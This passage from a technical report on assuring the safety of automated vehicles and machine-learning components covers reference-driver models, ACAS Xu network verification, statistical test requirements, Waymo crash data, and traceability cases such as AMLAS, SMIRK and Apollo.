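| Typical timing compared with the human driver (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The first model failed to prevent three of those crashes, or one in eight. All three involved a car that moved sideways quickly, and they happened because the model brakes only after a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds. In that time, a car that drifts at 0.5 m/s moves just over half a metre, but one that swerves at 2 m/s moves 2.3 metres and is already in the lane when the model brakes.

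The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite weakness. It compares how long the other car would take to drift into the automated car's path with how long the automated car would take to catch up and pass it. In the example with a 45-metre gap, catching up takes more than ten seconds, so a car 1.7 metres to the side triggers braking even if it drifts closer at only 0.2 m/s. In one of the real events, the model braked for a car two lanes away.

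Three crashes are few, and the drivers had all avoided a crash, since the events were near-crashes. But they were hardly exceptional drivers, since two thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they drove no better than average. A model of a competent driver should at least match them. An automated car could pass a comparison with the first model and still handle fast cut-ins worse than ordinary people do. The second model may set a stricter standard than any human could meet, because it has already slowed down for a movement that a careful driver would ignore.

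Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, built a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict) that has no fixed reaction delay. Its response time depends on how quickly the situation departs from what a driver would expect, so it reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. Waymo collects scenarios from human crashes, its own test driving and expert analysis. It simulates both its software and the reference driver in each scenario, then compares their collisions and risk of serious injury.

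In 2022 Waymo published a comparison using reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which NIEON and Waymo's software each replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and lowered the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and lowered the risk by 93%. NIEON is a demanding standard because real drivers look away and some are drunk. But Waymo designed the reference driver, the simulator and the software under test, and the results cover only conflicts that somebody else started, so they don't measure how often the software creates a conflict itself.

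A reference driver can also help sort the results of automated test generators, which search for situations in which a car crashes and tend to find many where no driver could avoid the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts them with the Fuzzy Safety Model, using the regulation's values. Because the model brakes early, this method may attribute to the automated car some crashes that a human could not have prevented.

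Regulators have since moved away from prescribing one model. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The UN regulation among them is No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. According to minutes on the same site, the drafts rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A proposed amendment to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no single approach would be preferred.

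This lets manufacturers avoid the faults of the two older models, but it also lets two manufacturers choose different reference drivers and reach opposite verdicts on the same cut-in. An assessor therefore has to examine the reference driver as closely as the car. Testing the reference driver against real near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did, is a good way to start.

### Aircraft that advise a turn

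The most closely studied learned decision is that of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers used optimisation to calculate a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) in a very large number of situations. The aircraft looks up its situation in the resulting table and follows the advisory with the best score.

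An early version of the table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the scores in less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Unlike most learned decisions, these networks have something close to a specification, because engineers can compare their outputs with the table.

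In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving that a statement about a network holds for every input in a given range, including the infinitely many that no test covers. Each of the 300 internal units in an ACAS Xu network either passes its value on or outputs zero. For any fixed combination of these behaviors, the network is a linear function that a solver can handle. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Reluplex avoids trying most of them by considering a unit's two behaviors separately only when necessary.

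The researchers wrote ten properties. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. Another requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks.

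These proofs were about actual networks, but each covered only a single output at a single moment. In the property about the intruder ahead, both aircraft fly at more than 950 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, and no turn could separate them in that time. A network whose earlier advice brought the aircraft into this position can satisfy the property and still fail to prevent the collision.

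Engineers must analyse the closed loop to find out whether the advice prevents collisions. In this loop, the network advises, the aircraft turns, the situation changes and the network advises again. This is another form of the condition EB(S) ⊆ S. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see whether an encounter could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. The early networks still allowed collisions, which the researchers confirmed by running the original networks on the encounters they had found.

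The result concerns a research prototype. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2020, specifies tables instead of networks. The networks are now used mainly as a benchmark for verification programs, the best of which can prove or disprove within minutes properties that took Reluplex hours or days. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed combining networks and tables. The aircraft would use a network where it has been proved to agree with the table, and would keep parts of the table for the remaining cases.

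The ACAS Xu case is discouraging for learned driving decisions, which are much harder to analyse. ACAS Xu involves five inputs, two aircraft and a table to compare with, while a car's planner may have to deal with dozens of road users and has no table of right answers to be checked against.

### From sensor data to trajectory in one step

Some developers now use the end-to-end design mentioned earlier, in which a single model turns camera images into a planned path. Such a model has no intermediate outputs that engineers could use to check most of the requirements described so far.

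| Requirement | Where it applies in a divided system | In a one-step model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m | Detector's output | Nowhere, unless the model also reports objects |
| Lateral position error of at most 0.66 m | Tracker's output | Nowhere |
| Correct forecast of a pedestrian's path | Predictor's output | Nowhere |
| Safe following distance | Planned trajectory | Still there, but the gap must come from another source |
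| At least as good as a reference driver | Motion of the car | Unchanged |

A one-step model also has a single risk budget instead of separate ones for perception and planning. The earlier cut-in example allowed 2 perception failures and 0.5 planning failures per million cut-ins, so a one-step model is allowed 2.5 failures per million. The total is the same, but engineers can no longer show that they meet it by testing a detector on images and proving properties of the planner. They have to test the whole model on complete cut-ins, and they can't tell from a failure alone whether the network missed the other car or detected it and chose the wrong action.

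One remedy is to make the network output what it has recognised. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving model is trained end to end but also produces a structured description of objects and roads, which the company uses to check trajectories while the car is driving. Engineers can measure recall on this description. High recall is weaker evidence here than in a system with separate perception and planning, because the network can identify a cyclist correctly and still plan a path that doesn't account for the cyclist. Engineers can test for this directly by removing the cyclist from a simulated scene and checking whether the path changes.

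Developers can also run a second system beside the network. In January 2026, NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz presented a car in which an end-to-end model drives while a conventional system, with separate perception and planning, runs in parallel as a safeguard. RSS suits such a checker well because its rules apply to any planner, and the requirements in the table apply again to the second system. Fallback controllers handle the case where the checker rejects a trajectory.

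As with redundant sensors, both systems can make the same mistake. If neither recognises an overturned truck, the trajectory will pass the check. If the checker uses the 43-metre distance in dense traffic, it will interrupt the network so often that developers will be tempted to loosen the braking assumptions. Loosening them changes a safety requirement, even though it looks like tuning.

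## How much evidence a probability requirement demands

To show that a vehicle meets a requirement such as "fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour", engineers need a great many observations, because such failures are rare. A record of 1,000 hours without a failure is consistent with a car that fails once in 2,000 hours or once in two billion.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out what a clean record supports, engineers look for the failure probability at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

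(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The same rule applies to hours of driving.

The 95% means that a system that violates the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. If a system passes, the probability that it meets the limit also depends on what was known about it beforehand.

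| Requirement | Limit | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Runway-sign component overlooks a sign | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 signs |
| Car fails to brake for a cut-in | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per cut-in | 1 million cut-ins |
| Car fails dangerously | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| Aircraft has a catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

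The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if one failure occurs and 6.3 if two occur. A car that fails once would need 47 million hours of testing to support a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Engineers should set the length of the test in advance, because extending a failed test until it passes gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

### Why testing cannot reach the rarest targets

At NASA in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft computers against a probability requirement, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than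 ten copies.

They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it improved as programmers removed bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, meeting the target would require a probability below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to get there, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

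Faster testing helps only when a system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input per day, tested at ten inputs per second, could reach the target in 1.3 years. Tests of cut-ins can be sped up less. A car encounters a dangerous cut-in about every ten hours, so a million of them would take ten million hours on the road. Staging one every five minutes on a test track would reduce this to about 83,000 hours, but the test is valid only if the staged cut-ins resemble real ones.

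Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level, even though another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

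Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this kind of calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

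### What driverless cars had shown by 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first example. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities, and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
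|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even the 95% upper limit for that small count, 7.8, is 87% below the human figure. This is strong evidence that the cars cause serious harm less often than human drivers do on these streets.

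The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion in an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

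Beating human drivers is far easier to demonstrate than meeting an absolute limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. At an assumed average of 20 mph, Waymo has driven for 13.6 million hours, less than half of the 30 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate that limit. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

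A record with no serious-injury crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo, for example, had no such crashes in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles, and so reports a 100% reduction in each city.

| City | Miles, millions | Crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that human drivers would also have none | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
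| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The Atlanta record would still be compatible with cars that are worse than human drivers, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the Los Angeles record.

More miles would not remove every doubt about the comparison. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. There are therefore fewer people in the cars to be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

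### How many images a sign detector needs

Requirements for a single model are much looser, so engineers can test them directly. Pai requires the runway-sign detector to miss at most 10% of test images and at most 12.4% in operation. Half of the gap between these rates, 0.012, is the tolerance ε for sampling error, and the other half is a safety margin. Pai accepts a probability δ of 0.001 that the measured rate is off by more than the tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, then gives the number of images:

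n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 7.60 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images.

Pai mentions that a normal approximation would need fewer images but does not calculate the number. For a miss rate p near 0.1, it gives

n ≈ z² · p(1 − p) / ε² = 3.29² × 0.09 / 0.000144, or about 6,800 images,

where z = 3.29 is the number of standard deviations that a normal distribution exceeds, in either direction, with probability 0.001.

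Hoeffding's inequality needs no assumption about the miss rate, so it covers even the least favourable case, a detector that misses half of all images. The approximation is valid only if the miss rate is near 0.1. At a miss rate of 0.124, it already requires about 8,200 images. In both formulas, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images required.

Both formulas also require independent images from the conditions in which the detector will work. Twelve images from one approach to a sign are not independent, and if the correlation between misses on the same sign is 0.5, they contain only as much information as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent images. A set of 26,393 such images would be equivalent to about 4,100 independent ones, too few even for the approximation.

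Engineers could instead take one image from each of 26,393 approaches, but if the whole component overlooks no sign, testing it directly takes only 15,000 approaches.

### Building the evidence from parts

If developers rely on road tests of the finished car, they build the system first and then need a large fleet and many years to show that it is safe. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap" and propose measuring the parts instead, then calculating the failure rate of the whole from those measurements.

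In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The obvious estimate for the first sensor, 0/1,000, would make it perfect. Werling and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with an assumption made beforehand, the prior. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the expected value after k failures in n trials is

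(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 11 / 1002², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, the developers would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure. Measuring the sensors separately takes roughly a hundredth of that.

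The 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is an expected value, and a cautious assessor would also want an upper limit. The factors 3.0, 4.7 and 6.3, from the rule of three and its extensions, give the sensors individual limits of 0.0030, 0.0047 and 0.0063. If each sensor were at its limit, the voting system would fail in 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, about six times the expected value.

Whether the sensors fail independently matters more. If all three fail together in one encounter in 10,000, perhaps because the pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the failure probability rises to 10⁻⁴ + 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the original estimate. The test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, since it has a 90% chance of containing no such case. To show by testing alone that joint failures are rarer than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the developers would need about 270,000 encounters, so they would no longer save any testing.

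A shared condition can have the same effect even if no single event blinds every sensor. Suppose heavy spray occurs in 1% of encounters and makes each of three sensors miss one pedestrian in ten, while in other conditions they miss none. Each sensor then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Two or more sensors fail in 2.8% of the encounters with spray, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ of all encounters. Multiplying the average rates would give 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 90 times too low. Werling and colleagues advise splitting the data by such common causes where engineers can identify them, but admit that the remaining dependence is hard to estimate because failures are so rare.

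Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side. No feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at the rates required. Developers must therefore use the design to argue that the failures are independent, and such an argument has no confidence level.

### What a prior can contribute

Werling and colleagues estimate failures per hour as (k + 1) / T, where k is the number of failures in T hours. For a lane-keeping system that drives 2,000 hours without a failure, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, a third of the upper bound from the rule of three. Under the same model, the system has only an even chance of driving another 2,000 hours without a failure. More generally, a system with no recorded failures is likely to keep running without one only for a much shorter period than the record covers.

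Assessors usually know more about a system than such a prior assumes, because they have seen how the developers worked, what they analysed and how earlier versions performed. They would have to guess to turn all this knowledge into an exact probability distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they instead state one belief and assume the worst about everything else.

Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure before the test that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁷. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ if the belief is right and just above 10⁻⁷ if it is wrong. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

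confidence = 0.9 · e^(−10⁻⁸t) / (0.9 · e^(−10⁻⁸t) + 0.1 · e^(−10⁻⁷t)).

This reaches 95% after 8.3 million hours, compared with 30 million by the rule of three. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 33 million hours, and one who starts 10% sure needs 57 million.

A strong prior thus replaces most of the driving, so it needs strong support of its own. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as required are often wrong. Even a 1% chance that the safety argument is flawed and the true rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour adds 10⁻⁶ to the expected rate, which is ten times the limit.

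### When the test and the road differ

All of these calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the vehicle will meet. In BMW's example of one way to achieve this, for vehicles that partly block the lane, developers record real cases with customers' cars, fit a statistical distribution to the positions, angles and speeds, and draw 1,000 random cases from it to re-enact on a test track. This method can only match the quantities that were recorded. If nobody recorded whether the sun was low, the re-enactments will not include low sun in the right proportion.

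Developers can also spoil a good test set by using it too often. If 20 versions of a model all slightly exceed the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the developers' access to the validation data.

Retraining creates another mismatch, because the evidence then comes from a model that is no longer in use. Retraining can change a network's output for any input, whereas correcting one line of a program leaves the other lines unchanged. Engineers can easily rerun the new model on stored images. Road miles driven with the old model are harder to reuse, because a car that brakes differently will get into different situations.

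A comparison of the two models can save some of the old evidence. Whenever the new model is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement.

Engineers can use unlabelled recordings to measure how often two versions of a system disagree. If the old sign detector missed 9% of images and the new one disagrees with it on 1%, the new one misses at most 10%. The method is of little use for a limit of 10⁻⁷, because two versions will rarely agree that closely.

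Waymo's crash statistics combine all its software releases, and the company relies on a separate safety process to approve each new one. If a release stayed in service for one month at the pace of spring 2026, it would drive about 17 million miles, in which human drivers would have 3.6 crashes with serious injuries. The release would have to go the whole month without one to show that it is better than human drivers, and even that would be barely enough evidence. The combined record is good evidence about how the company develops software, but much weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Traffic and weather also change even if the software does not, which is one reason for monitoring after release.

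### Including doubts about the data in the calculation

Safety cases often discuss such doubts in words but leave them out of the calculations. Kläs and colleagues include several of them in the calculation for their stop-sign component, which may overlook at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. They require 99.99% confidence that the component meets this limit and assume a test set of 100,000 images with stop signs. If the data are perfect, the model passes with fewer than 149 misses.

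The table adds one consideration at a time and shows the miss rate that the test must then demonstrate.

| Considerations included | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| A runtime check catches at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| GPS detects nearly all use outside Germany, half of the unintended use | 0.25% |
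| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The 30% comes from an example in which the runtime check catches 85 of about 200 misses. That is 42%, but 200 misses are too few to claim more than 30% at the required confidence. The calculation doesn't limit false warnings, so a check that warned about every image would pass.

Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. Taken alone, a label error rate of 0.1% lowers the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64. The method also cannot confirm a limit below the label error rate, so with 0.1% of labels wrong it could never confirm the runway-sign component's limit of 0.02%, however many images were tested. Another weakness is that the share of unintended use comes partly from expert judgement, and its confidence level is not a statistical result.

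Simon Burton, Benjamin Herd and a colleague take another approach to uncertain evidence. According to Pai, they use subjective logic to assess whether a component meets its safety requirements, but stop short of explaining how to derive the target values. Subjective logic divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, r successes and s failures give

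belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

BMW's third sensor, with 998 detections and 2 misses, gets a belief of 0.996, a disbelief of 0.002 and an uncertainty of 0.002. Counting half of the uncertainty as failure gives a failure probability of 3/1002, the same as the Bayesian estimate.

Now suppose that an assessor trusts the test data only 90%. A common rule moves a tenth of both belief and disbelief to uncertainty, which rises to 0.10, and the estimated miss rate increases from 0.3% to 5.3%. Few engineers would consider 5.3% a realistic miss rate for this sensor, but the calculation shows that another 1,000 encounters from the same source would hardly improve the result, so the developers should first show that the source is representative.

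## Linking a requirement to data, model and code

A test result counts as evidence for a safety requirement only if engineers know which requirement, model version and data it belongs to. They record this in trace links. Traceability means that someone can follow these links forward from a requirement to whatever implements and tests it, and backward from code or a test to the reason it exists.

### How the links work in ordinary avionics software

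An invented cabin-pressure warning shows a complete chain.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew when the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet |
| High-level software requirement | Switch the warning on within one second |
| Low-level requirement | Read the altitude every 0.2 seconds and set the warning flag after three consecutive readings above 10,000 feet |
| Source code | A counter that rises with each high reading, returns to zero after a normal one and sets the flag at three |
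| Tests | Two high readings give no warning, three give a warning |

Engineers who follow the links forward will notice any requirement that nobody has implemented or tested. If they follow the links backward, they may find code with no corresponding requirement, which means either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. If the limit drops to 9,500 feet, the links lead to one constant and two tests.

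In DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, how much developers must trace depends on the software level. At level D, they must trace high-level requirements to system requirements. From level C upwards, they must also trace source code to low-level requirements. At level A, they must also verify any machine code added by the compiler that has no counterpart in the source.

Some evidence suggests that the links are worth the effort. Patrick Mäder describes a controlled experiment in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, workshop proceedings edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017). Seventy-one people worked on programming tasks from two existing projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The experiment measured how well people change code, which is only part of what a safety assessor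 cares about.

### Where the chain breaks in a neural network

A small pedestrian detector may have 7.5 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes nearly all of them, and no single weight implements a requirement such as "detect pedestrians whatever they are wearing". Engineers can't trace a weight back to a particular requirement either, because each weight contributes to almost everything the model does.

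Code coverage also means little for a neural network. For software at level C and above, DO-178C requires developers to show that their tests execute every statement in the program. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so a test with a single photograph can execute nearly all of it.

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies. The difficulties they named included traceability, breaking requirements down, and writing specifications for data and annotations.

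In the proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán propose three possible end points for links that cannot end at a line of code: a "safety cage" around the opaque model, an interpretable model of the network, and the examples used to train and test it.

A safety cage is a wrapper that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can overrule it. If the cage is ordinary code, such as a rule that rejects detections of pedestrians floating above the road, engineers can trace and test it as they would the cabin warning. Tracing and testing the rule shows that the system will reject such detections, but provides no evidence about errors the rule does not cover. A cage that only rejects detections also cannot recover a pedestrian the model has missed.

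An interpretable account of the network would come closest to restoring the original chain, since an engineer could point to the part that responds to legs or to a walking posture. But the account has to be faithful to the network. Suppose engineers approximate a sign detector with readable rules that agree with it on 98% of signs. If the detector is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000, the 2% that the rules fail to explain is a hundred times the permitted failure rate.

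Links to training and test examples are the easiest to create. A reviewer can use them to confirm that the data include people in wheelchairs and to check what share of those in the test set the model recognised, but not to establish that the model learned what the developers intended from the training images, or how it will respond to a wheelchair unlike any in the collection.

### AMLAS as a chain of documents

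The University of York's AMLAS method organises these links into a six-stage process. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and apply them to the stop-sign detector. Each stage produces part of the safety case, along with documents, data or test results that the next stage uses.

| Stage | What developers produce | Stop-sign example |
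|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component | Detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 m; report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames; locate signs to within 1.2 m |
| 2. ML requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets and a record of how they were made | Images comparable to those from the car's camera; only signs found on UK roads; every viable combination of conditions |
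| 4. Training | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | A widely used detector, chosen from several candidates for its balance of misses and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have not used | Extra images of difficult cases, such as obscured signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about the vehicle's hardware and results of integration tests | The converted model, tested again on the vehicle's computer |

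Problems found at a later stage can send developers back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, for instance, they may have to revise the robustness requirement and collect more images.

The step from stage 1 to stage 2 shows how a documented link can fail. Average precision combines precision and recall over all possible confidence thresholds. A detector that finds 90% of signs without any false detections, but never finds the others at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. It satisfies the model requirement, but it misses 10% of frames, twice what the component requirement permits.

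Paterson and colleagues call for a justification of the 0.90. They suggest showing that a detection poor enough to violate it would also violate the 1.2-metre limit on position. But the safety case needs the reverse, namely that every model that reaches 0.90 also keeps within 1.2 metres.

The data requirements can call for a large number of images. The listed conditions have four grades each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Even if only half of them can occur, 100 images of each would require 86,400 images. In the example, the developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The rain requirement is then linked to the program that generates the synthetic rain, and someone has to show that this rain affects the detector in the same way as real rain.

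### SMIRK, a complete published chain

Companies seldom publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a public safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The software and 185 gigabytes of images are also public. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

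The system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This rules out both missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, which the researchers call ghost braking. To prevent ghost braking, they require at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres. For the same reason, the data must include objects that are not pedestrians, so the simulator produces scenes in which spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders cross the road.

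The developers trained the detector on three human figures and the cylinder, and used other figures and shapes for internal tests. A separate team verified the detector with figures of a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, and with cubes and pyramids. The detector alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK adds a safety cage.

Part of the cage is a second neural network, so a link from a requirement to the cage ends at another trained model. This network, an autoencoder, compresses the image of a detected object and then reconstructs it. It was trained on the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object, and the cage rejects it. The researchers use this check only for objects more than 10 metres away because it is unreliable at close range.

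The table gives the verification results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

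Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but their test report applies a looser limit than one of those requirements. The written requirement is that at most 1% of sequences may have more than one miss, while the report uses a limit of 3% without explaining the difference. Under the written limit, neither version of the system meets every requirement. The detector alone has too many false detections, and the version with the cage has too many sequences with more than one miss.

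The cage rejected every cube and pyramid. It also rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians whom the detector had found within 50 metres. The results for separate groups show that 2,546 of these images (92%) were of the construction worker. The cause may be his work clothes, because the network was trained on people in casual and business dress. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection leads to a series of misses.

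Within 80 metres, the complete component misses the construction worker almost nine times as often as the child, although the safety case identifies children as the most difficult group. The detector does have the most difficulty with children at long range. One of the requirements is to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, and the average miss rate of 3.2% does not show how much the rate varies between them.

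SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in each of 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. Two still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Both count as passed because the test requires only that braking begins.

### Apollo: a chain reconstructed from outside

SMIRK's developers built the links during development. Researchers had to reconstruct them afterwards for Apollo, the open-source driving software led by the Chinese company Baidu. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) documents their assessment of Apollo 7.0's perception system for use on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway.

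They first described this stretch of road as the ODD and used a hazard analysis to set safety goals with risk levels. They used fault trees to translate the goals for the whole vehicle into goals for its components, and wrote requirements for conventional software and for machine learning from the component goals. For each requirement, they listed design choices that could satisfy it, searched Apollo's published material for those choices, and recorded a verdict with reasons.

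Apollo's design met 38 of the 58 requirements. It met all of those for conventional software but fewer than half of those for machine learning.

The result fits the broken chain described above. Conventional software has well-known design measures that an assessor can find in the code, such as a timeout for a sensor that stops responding. Evidence about a model is largely in its training data and development records, which a developer can leave out when publishing the software. An outside assessor cannot always tell a missing safeguard from an undocumented one. Even in the 38 successes, a suitable design measure may still fail in operation.

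### From trained model to the program on the vehicle

Developers train a model on powerful computers, using software that would be too large or too slow for a vehicle, so they then convert the model, usually in several steps. A converter translates the network into another format and may merge or reorder its calculations. Developers often reduce the precision of the weights to save memory and time. Finally, they either generate source code from the network or load it into a runtime library, and a compiler produces instructions for the vehicle's processor.

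Each step can change the model's answers. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, because computers round intermediate results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

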